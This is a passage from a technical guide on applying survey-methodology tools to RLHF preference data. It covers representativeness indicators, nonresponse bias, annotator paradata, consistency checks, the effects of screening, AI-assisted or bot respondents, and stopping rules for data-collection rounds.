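| Participation in the two groups | R | CV | Share preferring the cautious reply (true value 55%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 48.6% |
| 10% and 4% | 0.94 | 0.43 | 48.6% |
| 0.1% and 0.04% | 0.9994 | 0.43 | 48.6% |

Schouten and colleagues also give a formula for the largest possible bias. It too divides by the mean propensity, so R is misleading only when people read it on its own.

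*R-indicators for Assessing Representativeness for Survey and Non-survey Data* (Shlomo, 2025) reports figures for the 2011 Dutch Crime Victimisation Survey that show the difference between R and the CV. A web questionnaire alone got a response rate of 28.7%, an R of 0.81 and a CV of 0.37. Sending interviewers to the people who hadn't answered raised the response rate to 57.9%. R rose only to 0.83, but the CV fell to 0.17, which cut the largest possible bias on a yes-or-no question from 18 percentage points to 8. The two measures can also rank protocols in opposite orders. A postal questionnaire had an R of 0.74, lower than the web questionnaire's, which suggests a worse sample, but its CV of 0.28 was also lower, which suggests a better one.

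Shlomo also breaks the CV down by trait. Among people who answered on the web, income contributed most to the unevenness (0.077), followed by age (0.061). Having a registered phone contributed 0.029 on its own, but adjusting for the other traits reduced this to 0.016, which was no longer statistically significant. People with and without registered phones probably took part at different rates largely because they also differed in other ways.

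### Pools that people join on their own

These calculations assume that researchers know whom they invited, which they don't when annotators volunteer. For this reason, Hadfield and Konya (2026) call propensities undefined for such samples in *The Global Representativeness Index*.

A developer can still calculate the CV, because it depends only on how likely the groups are to join relative to one another. In the running example, keen people are 50% of the population but 71.4% of the annotators, a ratio of 1.43. For reluctant people the ratio is 28.6/50, or 0.57. The standard deviation of these ratios is 0.43, the same CV as before. In general, if group $g$ makes up a fraction $w_g$ of the population and $s_g$ of the annotators,

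$$CV = \sqrt{\sum_g w_g \left(\frac{s_g}{w_g} - 1\right)^2}$$

A profile questionnaire and census figures are enough to calculate how far the annotators are from the population. Bianchi et al., in *Estimation of response propensities and indicators of representative response*, developed a more general method that covers several traits at once and needs population totals but no data on people who did not take part.

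Shlomo describes its use in a 2021 British survey of ethnic and religious inequality. Researchers checked the indicators daily while people joined online, and directed recruitment towards underrepresented groups. Of the 14,215 people in the final sample, 3,141 came from Prolific, a platform that also supplies annotators to AI developers. Despite the daily checks, the sample had too many people under 35.

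Hadfield and Konya propose a simpler index: one minus half the sum of the absolute differences between $s_g$ and $w_g$. It is 0.79 in the running example, near the top of the range they label "good". The half-sum, 0.21, is also the largest bias that differences between the groups could cause in a yes-or-no share, so a "good" score is compatible with an error of 21 percentage points.

The score also depends heavily on which traits it includes. Hadfield and Konya applied their index to Global Dialogues, a survey of attitudes to AI with about 1,000 people per wave from 50 to 70 countries. The survey's average score over seven waves was 0.99 on gender, 0.83 on continent and 0.60 on country, but only 0.34 on country, gender and age combined. Even an ideal choice of 1,000 people would have scored only about 0.79 on that combination, because it divides the world into 2,699 groups. A score is hard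 to interpret without its list of traits. Schouten and colleagues advise using the same list when comparing surveys, which for a developer means fixing the list before the first round.

Small batches also inflate the CV. Even if everyone in the population were equally likely to join, $n$ annotators divided among $k$ groups would show a CV of around $\sqrt{(k-1)/n}$ by chance. With ten groups, that is 0.42 for 50 annotators, about as bad as the running example, and 0.11 for the 735 annotators that $100,000 bought in the earlier cost calculation. Statistical models of propensity can instead make a small sample look too representative. Schouten and colleagues point out that if researchers keep only the traits with a statistically significant effect, a sample of ten people will show none and R will be a perfect 1.

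### Whether low participation means high bias

In 2008, Groves and Peytcheva collected 959 estimates of nonresponse bias from 59 studies. They stressed that the bias varied widely between estimates within the same study, and many survey researchers concluded that the response rate is a poor indicator of bias.

Brick and Tourangeau (2017), in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, reanalysed the data and found that the response rate matters more than this suggests. They measured bias as the difference between the respondents' figure and the full sample's figure, divided by the full sample's figure. Across individual estimates, the correlation between bias and the response rate was only −0.19, according to Tourangeau's later summary. When they averaged the bias within each study and gave more weight to studies with more estimates, the correlation strengthened to −0.40, and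 to −0.55 for proportions alone. Without the weighting, these correlations were −0.26 and −0.32. Differences between studies accounted for 21 to 40% of the variation in bias.

For preference data, this suggests that a low participation rate predicts the bias in any one comparison poorly, but predicts the average bias across a dataset better. The average probably matters more, because a reward model learns from all the comparisons together.

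Raising the response rate can also make the respondents less representative. Schouten and colleagues describe a 1998 Dutch survey of living conditions in which official registers supplied the true figures for everyone in the sample. After one month, 47.2% of the sample had responded, and 12.9% of the respondents had a parent born abroad, compared with 15.0% of the full sample. A second month raised the response rate to 59.7%, but the share of respondents with a parent born abroad fell to 12.5%. In that month, interviewers telephoned people who had a listed landline and visited the others again, so they may have mostly reached people similar to those who had already responded.

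The most reassuring evidence is from *Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025), which examined 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020. Response rates fell by 7 to 8 percentage points per decade, but bias did not increase. To measure bias without outside data, the paper checked whether about half of the married respondents in two-person households were women. This check works for hundreds of surveys, but a survey could pass it and still miss most people who distrust institutions. The paper also cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers that found more bias where response rates were lower.

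All of these surveys started from a random sample. When people choose to join, a larger pool may not reduce the bias. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) proves that if people's answers affect whether they take part, the correlation in the bias formula does not shrink to zero as the population grows. *How accurate are self-selection web surveys?* (2008) found that bias can be much larger in self-selected surveys than in surveys of random samples, and that statistical corrections don't reliably remove it.

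Direct comparisons of random and opt-in samples have produced mixed results. *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples* found random samples the most accurate and opt-in panels the least, even after demographic weighting. But in a 2016 Pew Research Center study that Eckman and colleagues show in their course, the best opt-in sample missed 20 benchmarks by an average of 5.8 points, while Pew's randomly recruited panel missed them by 7.8. Developers therefore can't assume that an expensive random sample will be more accurate than every opt-in pool, or that all opt-in pools are equally accurate.

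### How crowdworkers differ from the public

According to research that Eckman and colleagues summarise in their course, crowdworkers are younger and better educated than the public, but have lower incomes and spend more time at home and more time alone. A developer could correct the age balance with census figures, but few would think to ask annotators how much time they spend alone. It's plausible that people who are often alone want something different from a chatbot, although these studies didn't test that.

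Such differences matter only if they affect what annotators choose. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, cite earlier findings that annotators' political views and racial attitudes influence which texts they call toxic. They also tested how an unbalanced pool affects a model. They took 3,000 tweets, each with 12 real judgments of whether it was offensive, and imagined a population with equal numbers of lenient and strict people. Lenient people were less likely than the real annotators to call a tweet offensive, and strict people were more likely by the same amount. They varied that amount from 5 to 30 percentage points.

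They then trained small language models on simulated labels. One set had six lenient and six strict annotators per tweet, another had six and three, and a third had nine and three. The models trained on the unbalanced sets were about as accurate as those trained on the balanced set at predicting whether a tweet was offensive. But their predicted probabilities were further from the true share of people who found it offensive, and the gap grew as the difference between lenient and strict people increased. This held even for tweets that 40 to 60% of the original annotators had called offensive. Results for hate speech were less clear, probably because few tweets counted as hate speech.

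This kind of damage would be easy to miss in RLHF. Developers often check a reward model by how often it picks the response that annotators preferred, but the size of the reward difference also affects how the main model trains. In the running example, the true 55% corresponds to a reward difference of +0.20 in favour of the cautious reply, and the biased 48.6% to −0.06. Both are close to zero, so a reward model that learned the biased difference would lose little accuracy, even if it made similar mistakes on thousands of comparisons.

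The experiment shows how a given difference between groups carries over to a model. The researchers chose the size of the differences in the experiment, so it doesn't show how large they are in real annotator pools. To find out, a developer would have to give the same comparisons to its annotators and to a separate sample from the target population.

### What the indicators miss

Suppose the keen group in the running example enjoys using chatbots and the reluctant group is wary of them. If both groups have the same mix of ages, sexes and education levels, a developer who records only those traits will find the same 7% participation rate in every category. R will be 1 and the CV will be 0, but the sample will still understate support for the cautious reply by 6.4 points.

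Schouten and colleagues call a sample representative in the strong sense if everyone has the same propensity to respond, and in the weak sense if the average propensity is the same in every recorded category. Researchers can test only the weak version. Half the CV therefore limits only the bias from recorded traits, and weighting the answers later can correct only for those traits.

A developer should compare annotators with the population on the traits that best predict people's preferences, which may not be the usual demographic ones. It could ask annotators how often they use AI and how much they trust it, using the same wording as a good national survey so that it can compare their answers with population figures.

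The indicators are also based on the number of annotators, although a reward model is trained on their comparisons. If the 500 keen annotators each complete twice as many comparisons as the 200 reluctant ones, they supply 83% of the data instead of 71%. The measured share preferring the cautious reply then falls to 45%, and the CV rises from 0.43 to 0.67. A developer should therefore also calculate the CV from each group's share of the comparisons.

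Even if the pool is balanced, the annotators who judge a given comparison may not be. Eckman and colleagues note in their course that no single item can have a representative set of judges unless the whole sample labels it. In the running example, 36% of comparisons with the usual three annotators would include nobody from the reluctant group. With a perfectly balanced pool, the figure would still be 12.5%, and the majority of three would pick the encouraging reply 43% of the time, even though most of the population prefers the cautious one. Better recruiting can't fix this, so the developer has to keep every answer together with the annotator's profile. The reward model can then learn from thousands of comparisons how the groups differ.

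## What to record while a round is running

A profile describes an annotator before the work starts. A developer also needs to know who turned the work down, who left halfway, who has stopped reading the responses and what each usable answer costs. Survey researchers learn this from paradata, which are easy to record during data collection but mostly impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

### How the NSFG predicted the next interview

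Groves and Heeringa list the data that researchers collected in the NSFG's sixth cycle before interviewers visited any homes. The data included each interviewer's experience and training results. The staff who listed addresses noted whether an area had abandoned buildings, walled-off streets, signs that residents didn't speak English, or anything that might make an interviewer feel unsafe. For each housing unit, they noted locked gates, the number of units in the building, visible toys, and signs that an adult was home during the day.

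Interviewers then logged the time, day and outcome of every call. When somebody answered, they recorded whether that person asked a question, said it was a bad time or made a negative remark about the survey. The survey had a short screening interview about who lived in the household and a long interview about fertility. Interviewers logged their hours on each, as well as on travel and administration. Travel took up about 38% of an interviewer's working day.

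From these records, the researchers could estimate each evening the chance that the next call to a household would produce an interview. They used logistic regression, with one record per call:

$$P(\text{interview on next call}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

This is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula, but the household's history replaces the difference in rewards. Each $x$ is a recorded fact, and each $b$ measures how strongly that fact raises or lowers the chance of an interview.

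For the screening interview, the starting value $b_0$ was −9.37. Having had at least one earlier contact with the household added 8.74, each earlier call subtracted 0.12, and each earlier contact subtracted 0.065. If an interviewer had called once and spoken to someone, and nothing else in the model applied, the sum was −0.815 and the chance of an interview on the next call was 31%. Four more calls with no answer lowered that chance to about 22%. A negative remark subtracted 1.42, which without those four calls would have lowered the chance from 31% to 10%.

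If an interviewer had called once and found nobody in, the model's estimated chance of an interview on the next call was about 1 in 13,000. This looks wrong, because interviewers surely complete some short screenings the first time someone opens the door. Perhaps the variable for earlier contact also counted the contact at which the interview took place. Every predictor has to be measured before the event it predicts. A developer could make a similar mistake by using the total time an annotator spent in a session to predict whether they would finish it.

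A separate model for the long interview could also use information from the screening. Teenagers were somewhat more likely to give an interview (+0.25) and Spanish speakers less likely (−0.30), but earlier resistance was a much stronger predictor (−2.28). Supervisors used the predictions to direct interviewers, and the researchers used them to choose the subsample for the last phase. In that phase, the response rate was 35% in the group with the lowest predicted propensities and 54% in the group with the highest. The predictions were less informative about cost, since interviews per call ranged only from 0.13 to 0.17 across the groups.

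### Using earlier rounds to improve predictions

Such a model has little data to learn from in the first weeks, and the people who respond early are often the easiest to persuade. West, Wagner and colleagues (2019), in *Deriving Priors for Bayesian Prediction of Daily Response Propensity*, tested whether information from outside the current survey quarter could help. They gave each coefficient a prior, a best guess with a stated uncertainty, and updated it as new calls came in. For a single coefficient, the result is roughly a weighted average:

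$$b = \frac{b_{\text{prior}}/v_{\text{prior}} + b_{\text{new}}/v_{\text{new}}}{1/v_{\text{prior}} + 1/v_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $v$ is the variance of each estimate, so the more certain estimate gets more weight. Suppose the estimated effect of skipping a task on the chance of returning the next day was −0.8 in earlier rounds (standard error 0.2) and is +0.1 in the first three days of the new round (standard error 0.6). The combined estimate is −0.71. If the new round's own estimate later becomes −0.3 with a standard error of 0.1, the combined estimate becomes −0.4.

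West and colleagues tried this on five NSFG quarters between 2015 and 2016. They took priors from the eight preceding quarters, from the last quarter alone, or from eight published studies, which covered only 33 of the model's 72 coefficients. Predictions with priors from the eight quarters generally settled sooner than predictions without priors, especially in the early and middle weeks, when managers decide whether to change the protocol. Priors from the literature also did fairly well. The differences were clearest in two of the five quarters.

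The researchers judged each day's predictions by how close they came to those of a model fitted to the whole quarter, which measures how quickly the predictions settled more than how well they forecast behaviour. Even the final models were modest forecasters. Given one successful and one unsuccessful call, they assigned the higher probability to the successful one 65 to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

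The NSFG was also unusually stable, with the same design and similar response rates from quarter to quarter. Preference collection changes more between rounds, because annotators see a new model's responses and may get different pay. A developer can still use data from earlier rounds to set priors, but should give those priors a larger variance when the protocol has changed.

### What to record about annotators

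The NSFG's records have fairly direct counterparts in preference collection. Each one is a sign of some error or cost, and each can mislead.

| Record | What it can signal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations, by group and source | Coverage error | One person may receive several invitations |
| Refusals | Nonresponse bias | Most people ignore an invitation without refusing it |
| Dropouts | Nonresponse bias, recruitment cost | People may leave over the pay, the subject matter or a better job |
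| Time per comparison | Measurement error, labour cost | A fast answer may be careless or easy |
| Revisions | Unclear instructions or responses | A changed answer may show confusion or care |
| Position of the chosen response | Careless answering | Short runs on one side happen by chance |
| Agreement between annotators | Measurement error, poor validity | It falls when values differ and rises when people share a mistake |
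| Payment per usable comparison | Cost | Buyers often pay for bad work without noticing |

In their course, Eckman and colleagues recommend recording time per item, revision patterns and annotators' confidence. They also advise monitoring agreement live and having annotators pass a "gold set" of test items before they start. A gold set works for facts and for obviously broken responses, but on questions of value it has the same drawback as InstructGPT's agreement filter.

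If a data company does the recruiting, it holds most of these records, so the developer's contract should require the company to share them. Records of invitations and refusals matter most, because nobody can calculate a participation rate without them. Developers also need to record which version of the model wrote each response and with what settings, which a survey with a fixed questionnaire doesn't have to do.

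Time per comparison is especially easy to misread. Reading two 200-word responses at 250 words a minute takes 96 seconds, so an annotator who chooses after ten seconds probably hasn't read both. But if one response refuses a harmless request in its first line, ten seconds may be enough. A developer should judge an annotator's time against the length of the text and other people's times on similar comparisons.

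Even then, speed is weak evidence. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, cites earlier studies in which checks for fast answers, or for always picking the same option, missed most of the people who made no effort to answer truthfully.

### Whether an answer reflects a preference at all

An annotator can read both responses carefully and still have no preference between them. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse showed that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

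*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to preference data. It distinguishes non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and from measurement artifacts, which arise when someone misunderstands the task or doesn't read. A genuine preference should stay much the same when researchers ask again later, reword the question or change the order.

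In addition to the repeated comparisons described earlier, developers can reword the prompt without changing its meaning to check whether annotators were reacting to particular words. They can also swap the positions of the two responses to measure how many choices depend on position. Suppose 60% of annotators choose response A when it comes first and 48% when it comes second. If the whole gap comes from people who always pick the first response, they supply 12% of the answers, and 55% of everyone else (0.48/0.88) prefers A.

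These tests can't detect annotators who interpret the instructions differently but apply their interpretation consistently. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and both can be consistent. Developers have to ask annotators how they read the instructions.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in two existing datasets that used 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored AI responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers used a language model to find items with nearly the same meaning that the same person had scored, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

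| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of scores examined | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median annotator's own rate | 56% | 37% |
| Average difference over all pairs | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. If 80% of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by at least 59 points on average to produce an overall average of 23.7. Yet the 44 inconsistent cases with identical text differed by an average of only 35 points.

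The 36% for PluriHarms includes pairs of prompts that weren't equivalent, so some of those differences were justified. The three pairs that did mean the same thing give a more useful estimate, which is still high. For those pairs, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

Some annotators scored the same or reworded content very differently. One PRISM annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave the maximum harm score to one wording of a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to another.

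The researchers also sorted the 44 PRISM cases by probable cause: 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one genuine but unsettled opinion. These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers had picked only inconsistent cases. They also assigned causes partly by content, reasoning that a greeting gives people little reason to have a preference.

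It is unclear how far these findings apply to comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract question. A person's score for one response may also drift from 87 to 54 while they still prefer it to the alternative.

Inconsistency affected the overall results in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The paper takes this as evidence that inconsistency pushes the ratings in one direction and won't average out.

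The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the shift that filtering causes, but its analysis gives them as the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves. If the halves supply equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points.

The rating scale may partly explain the link between consistency and strictness. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can hardly be inconsistent by 15 points, even if they rate carelessly. Removing annotators at random would also change some verdicts, so a developer who repeats this analysis should compare its figure with the change from random removal. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

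### Who disappears when annotators are removed

Filtering out inconsistent annotators can also remove a point of view. In PluriHarms, the annotators this would remove were on average less worried about harm, a view that may be common in the target population. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so Ghafouri and colleagues found no sign that filtering would remove a much larger share of one group than another. They couldn't rule out small effects.

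Other ways of screening people do affect groups unequally. Mercer tested three of them on 11,114 people who took an opt-in survey after the 2024 US election. One method used trap questions, such as whether people had visited the International Space Station (10% said yes) or used a social media platform that Pew had made up (6% said yes). Overall, 18% of the sample failed at least one trap question. The rate was 22 percentage points higher for people who said they were Hispanic than for non-Hispanic white people, and 9 points higher for men than for women.

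According to Mercer, many of the people caught had probably lied about being Hispanic. Surveys often look for Hispanic respondents, so the claim can help someone qualify, and people who say yes to everything also say yes to that question. A developer who knows only the removal rates can't tell whether the people removed had falsely claimed to be Hispanic, in which case removing them makes the Hispanic part of the sample more accurate, or really were Hispanic, in which case it makes that part less accurate.

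Checking identities may not improve data quality. Mercer also kept only the people whose names and addresses matched a national voter file, which excluded 64% of the sample and made the remaining data worse. Before either check, an answer was on average 7 points more popular when it came first than when it came later. Screening with trap questions reduced this gap to 3 points, but matching raised it to 9. About half the sample had declined to give their details, and they answered more carefully than those who agreed.

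Removing bad answers can also make the overall estimate less accurate. Before screening, Mercer's sample showed Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48%. Removing the respondents who failed trap questions put Harris ahead by 3 points, although Trump had won. The genuine respondents leaned towards Harris, but the bogus ones tended to say they had voted for the winner, which had hidden that lean. A developer should therefore recalculate how much the remaining pool differs from the population after every set of removals.

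The earlier lending example illustrates how screening could distort the results. Suppose the pool starts with equal numbers of keen and reluctant people, and screening removes 10% of the keen annotators and 32% of the reluctant ones, a gap as large as the one between Pew's Hispanic and white respondents. The reluctant group then makes up 43% of the pool, and support for the cautious reply falls from 55% to 53%. Weighting can correct this if the reluctant people who were removed had the same preferences as those who stayed.

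Before removing an annotator, a developer should have at least two kinds of evidence, such as a failed attention test and a strong tendency to choose one side. The developer should keep the removed answers in a separate file so that it can train the reward model with and without them and compare the results.

### AI agents and annotators who use AI

Some online participants are AI agents that complete the work with no person involved, and others are people who ask a chatbot for the answer. In both cases, the developer collects another model's answers instead of people's preferences.

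Estimates conflict on how many survey responses come from AI agents. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11 to 16% of responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models. Differences in quality between human respondents on different kinds of platform were several times more important than agents.

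Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the recruitment platform Prolific funded the study, employs two of its authors and built its AI detector. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 surveys from people, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 2.4%. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, objected that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't released it.

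*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people who took them in person. After correcting for those false alarms, the range is about 4% to 40%. Careless people at home may fail more often than people in a room with a researcher, so the upper figures could include many humans. Researchers have mistaken humans for bots before. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a 2022 paper that attributed more than 97% of its questionnaire responses to bots, which later papers disputed.

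*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on people who use chatbots. The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, to 712,930 pieces of work. Workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of this work, although 68% of them had used it for at least one piece. The busiest 5% of AI users, 21 people, accounted for 64% of the cases.

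About 53% of the AI-assisted work involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't check. About 55% involved attitudes, preferences or other personal judgements. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted work, including all 60 cases with a recorded payment decision where the instructions had banned AI. A record of approved work is therefore no evidence that an annotator did it without AI.

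The 1% figure may be too low for preference work. Sehgal and colleagues couldn't see whether workers used other chatbots, and they found that ChatGPT use was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, which include much annotation. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work. The risk is greater when a few annotators do most of the work. In Bai and colleagues' project, about 20 people made 80% of the comparisons, so if one of them had handed everything to a chatbot, roughly 4% of the data would have been contaminated.

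Attention and consistency tests won't reliably catch any of this. When Gordon and colleagues ran AI chatbots through their own survey, the chatbots scored better than people on nearly every measure of quality, so a strict quality filter could raise the chatbots' share of the data. A developer could instead check whether an annotator's choices match a popular chatbot's far more often than other annotators' choices do. A high match rate would only justify a follow-up conversation, because some people prefer the same responses a chatbot would choose.

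### Thresholds and actions

A developer should decide before the round starts what reading on each indicator will lead to action. The thresholds below suit a batch of the size costed earlier, with 735 people making 28 comparisons each. Most are starting points to revise after the first round, but a few have firmer support. The 5-point limit on the order effect lies between Pew's averages before and after trap questions. The limit for choosing the same side is 23 or more of the 28 choices. An annotator choosing at random would reach it about once in 1,100 cases, so chance alone should flag fewer than one of the 735 people. A limit of 20 would flag about 26 by chance.

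| Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's share of the comparisons | CV above 0.20, which allows a bias of up to 10 points | Invite more people from the groups that fall short and cap the busiest annotators |
| Dropouts | One group leaves at 1.5 times the overall rate | Ask people why they left, then review pay and subject matter |
| Time per comparison | Under a quarter of the expected time on a third of an annotator's comparisons | Check their attention tests and position choices |
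| Position of chosen responses | 23 of 28 on the same side | Show the annotator some comparisons again with the order swapped |
| Order effect across the pool | More than 5 points | Check each recruitment source, then the interface |
| Repeated comparisons | People repeat their choice no more often than chance predicts (61% for a 73–27 split) | Check the wording, and don't treat disagreement as a difference in values |
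| Agreement between annotators | Changes by more than 5 points in a week | Review the instructions and the mix of comparisons before blaming annotators |
| Suspected AI use | More failures than the test's false-alarm rate explains | Hold back the flagged answers and retest those annotators |
| Removals | One group loses annotators at 1.5 times the overall rate | Review each case by hand and recruit replacements from that group |
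| Cost per usable comparison | 20% above plan | Compare recruitment sources after discarding unusable answers |

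## Deciding when a round has yielded what it can

A batch of comparisons can pass all these checks and still not be worth its price, because it doesn't change the estimates. Survey researchers face the same problem when deciding whether to visit a household an eleventh time. They look for phase capacity, the point at which more effort under the same protocol stops changing an estimate. Each estimate reaches phase capacity separately, and once the important ones have, the money can be better spent on a different protocol.

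Groves and Heeringa suggest why estimates settle. Some people take part because the topic interests them, others for the payment or because of who is running the survey. After enough calls, the interviewer has tried everything the protocol offers, and later calls bring in more of the same kinds of people.

### How the NSFG arrived at 10 to 14 calls

The first phase of the NSFG's sixth cycle lasted nine weeks, covered only part of the sample and had no limit on calls. As interviews came in, the researchers plotted two lines for each key estimate, such as the share of women who had ever had sex. One line showed separate estimates for people interviewed on the first call, the second call and so on, and the other showed the cumulative estimate from everyone interviewed up to that call.

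The first line became erratic at high call numbers, where it was based on few interviews, so the researchers used it mainly to see the trend in the early calls. If later calls kept bringing in different answers, they checked whether the cumulative line was still changing enough to matter. For the vast majority of key estimates, that line had settled by 10 to 14 calls. They counted an estimate as stable if it would lead to the same substantive conclusion, which is a judgement rather than a statistical test.

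The researchers then capped calls at 10 to 14 in the later phases, which eliminated up to 9% of screening calls. At 4.2 minutes per call, they estimated that this saved 800 to 1,000 interviewer hours, or about 11,000 to 14,000 calls. At the $25 an hour that Groves and Heeringa give for interviewers on the Chicago survey, the saving would be $20,000 to $25,000.

They also warned that an estimate can level off and then start moving again, so they recommended allowing a very large number of calls in the first phase, at least for part of the sample. A developer could likewise let one early batch run well past the point where it seems finished.

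### Watching the estimate most likely to move

A survey may produce hundreds of estimates, too many to watch closely. Groves and Heeringa suggest choosing one that is unusually sensitive to a particular error. Their example for the error of failing to reach people is the percentage of households made up of one person who works outside the home and has a locked entrance or an answering machine. Such people are seldom home and are hard to reach even when they are.

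In a series of telephone surveys, this estimate rose from 2.2% after one call to 3.12% after ten and 3.15% after 15, so ten calls had brought it to 99% of its final value. If missed contacts affect no other estimate more than this one, the others must be at least that close to their final values by then.

The reasoning covers only error from missed contacts. An indicator of that error may stabilize while refusals continue to distort other estimates. The researchers could also check their indicator against the Current Population Survey, which is a weaker benchmark now that its response rate has fallen.

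A developer can repeat the same comparisons, called anchor items, in every round. Because annotators are usually easy to contact, it should choose items whose answers vary with how willing people are to take part. It could find these by searching earlier rounds for comparisons on which people who joined at the first invitation disagreed most with people who needed several.

### What surveys lose by stopping sooner

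*Fieldwork effort, response rate, and the distribution of survey outcomes* (Sturgis, Williams and colleagues, 2017) examined 541 questions from six face-to-face surveys in the UK. After one call to each address, when response rates were 7 to 22%, percentages differed from their final values by an average of 1.6 points. After five calls, the average difference was 0.4 points. The largest difference for any question was 6.6 points after one call and 1.4 points after five. Of the four questions with the largest differences after one call, two asked about internet use, one about hours spent away from home and one about visits to the pub, so questions like these would make good sensitive indicators.

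These figures measure distance from the final sample, which missed between 24 and 46% of the people the surveys were meant to interview. The gap shrinks partly because everyone interviewed within five calls is also in the final sample. Sturgis and colleagues add that interviewers who knew they had only five calls might use them differently.

Official registers make a stricter test possible, because they supply the true figures for nonrespondents. Lundquist and Särndal, in *Aspects of Responsive Design for the Swedish Living Conditions Survey*, followed 8,220 people through a 2009 telephone survey. Main fieldwork lasted five weeks, with up to 20 call attempts for some people, and a three-week follow-up then used the same procedure. The researchers adjusted the estimates for nonresponse at each stage and compared them with the registers:

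| Stage | Response rate | Error, people on sickness allowance | Error, income | Error, people employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 12.8% | +10.5% | −0.05% | −1.3% |
| 3 attempts | 32.8% | +1.6% | −0.4% | +0.2% |
| 8 attempts | 53.0% | +1.0% | +2.4% | +2.4% |
| End of main fieldwork | 60.4% | −0.9% | +3.3% | +2.9% |
| End of follow-up | 67.4% | −3.6% | +2.9% | +3.1% |

Tourangeau, summarising a later version of the study, says that the bias was lowest after five to ten attempts and then grew. In this table, the average error is smallest after three attempts. Nobody could have picked the best time to stop without the registers. The error for sickness allowance was small in the middle only because the estimate was moving from too high to too low.

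Lundquist and Särndal also concluded that the respondents became less representative, since R fell from 0.90 to 0.74. But R tends to fall as participation rises from a low level, and the coefficient of variation, calculated from their figures, improved from 0.38 to 0.20. Participation was therefore becoming more even across the recorded traits while the errors in income and employment grew. The researchers had already adjusted for those traits, so the remaining errors must have come from differences they didn't capture.

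They then simulated a stopping rule by deleting data. They divided the sample into eight groups by education, home ownership and country of birth, and ended calls to any group whose response rate had passed 65% at either of two checkpoints. This cut call attempts by 8.2%, from 53,258 to 48,883. The response rate fell to 63.9%, but the error for sickness allowance shrank from 3.6% to 1.6%, and the other two errors shrank slightly. According to Tourangeau, stopping each group at 50% would have saved more than a third of the attempts and produced the most balanced sample of the strategies tested.

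The US Medical Expenditure Panel Survey tried a stopping rule in the field in 2017. When a household with a low predicted chance of responding had received too many visits, generally six, managers took it off the interviewer's list, because interviewers are often reluctant to stop when told to. A supervisor could put the household back but usually closed the case. The rule saved 8,500 visits. Tourangeau does not report whether it affected the estimates, so this is evidence that such a rule is workable and saves money, but it is little evidence about accuracy.

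### Formal stopping rules

The NSFG's researchers judged stability by eye. Rao, Glickman and Glynn (2007), in *Stopping rules for surveys with multiple waves of nonrespondent follow‐up*, proposed statistical tests instead. They wanted to know when they could stop mailing questionnaires to women in a pregnancy prevention study, where the estimate was the share using birth control. A wave here means the answers that arrive between one mailing and the next. Lewis, in *Testing for Phase Capacity in Surveys with Multiple Waves of Nonrespondent Follow-Up*, describes three versions, of which this one performed best:

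1. After the latest wave, fit a model that predicts answers from what is known about everyone in the sample, and use it to fill in the missing answers. Do this five times with random variation, to reflect the uncertainty.
2. Delete the latest wave's answers, refit the model to the earlier waves, and fill in the gaps five times again.
3. For each person, subtract one version from the other. Anyone who answered before the latest wave contributes zero.
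4. Average the differences and calculate a standard error that includes the variation between the five versions.
5. If the average does not differ significantly from zero, the latest wave has changed nothing detectable, and the survey has reached phase capacity.

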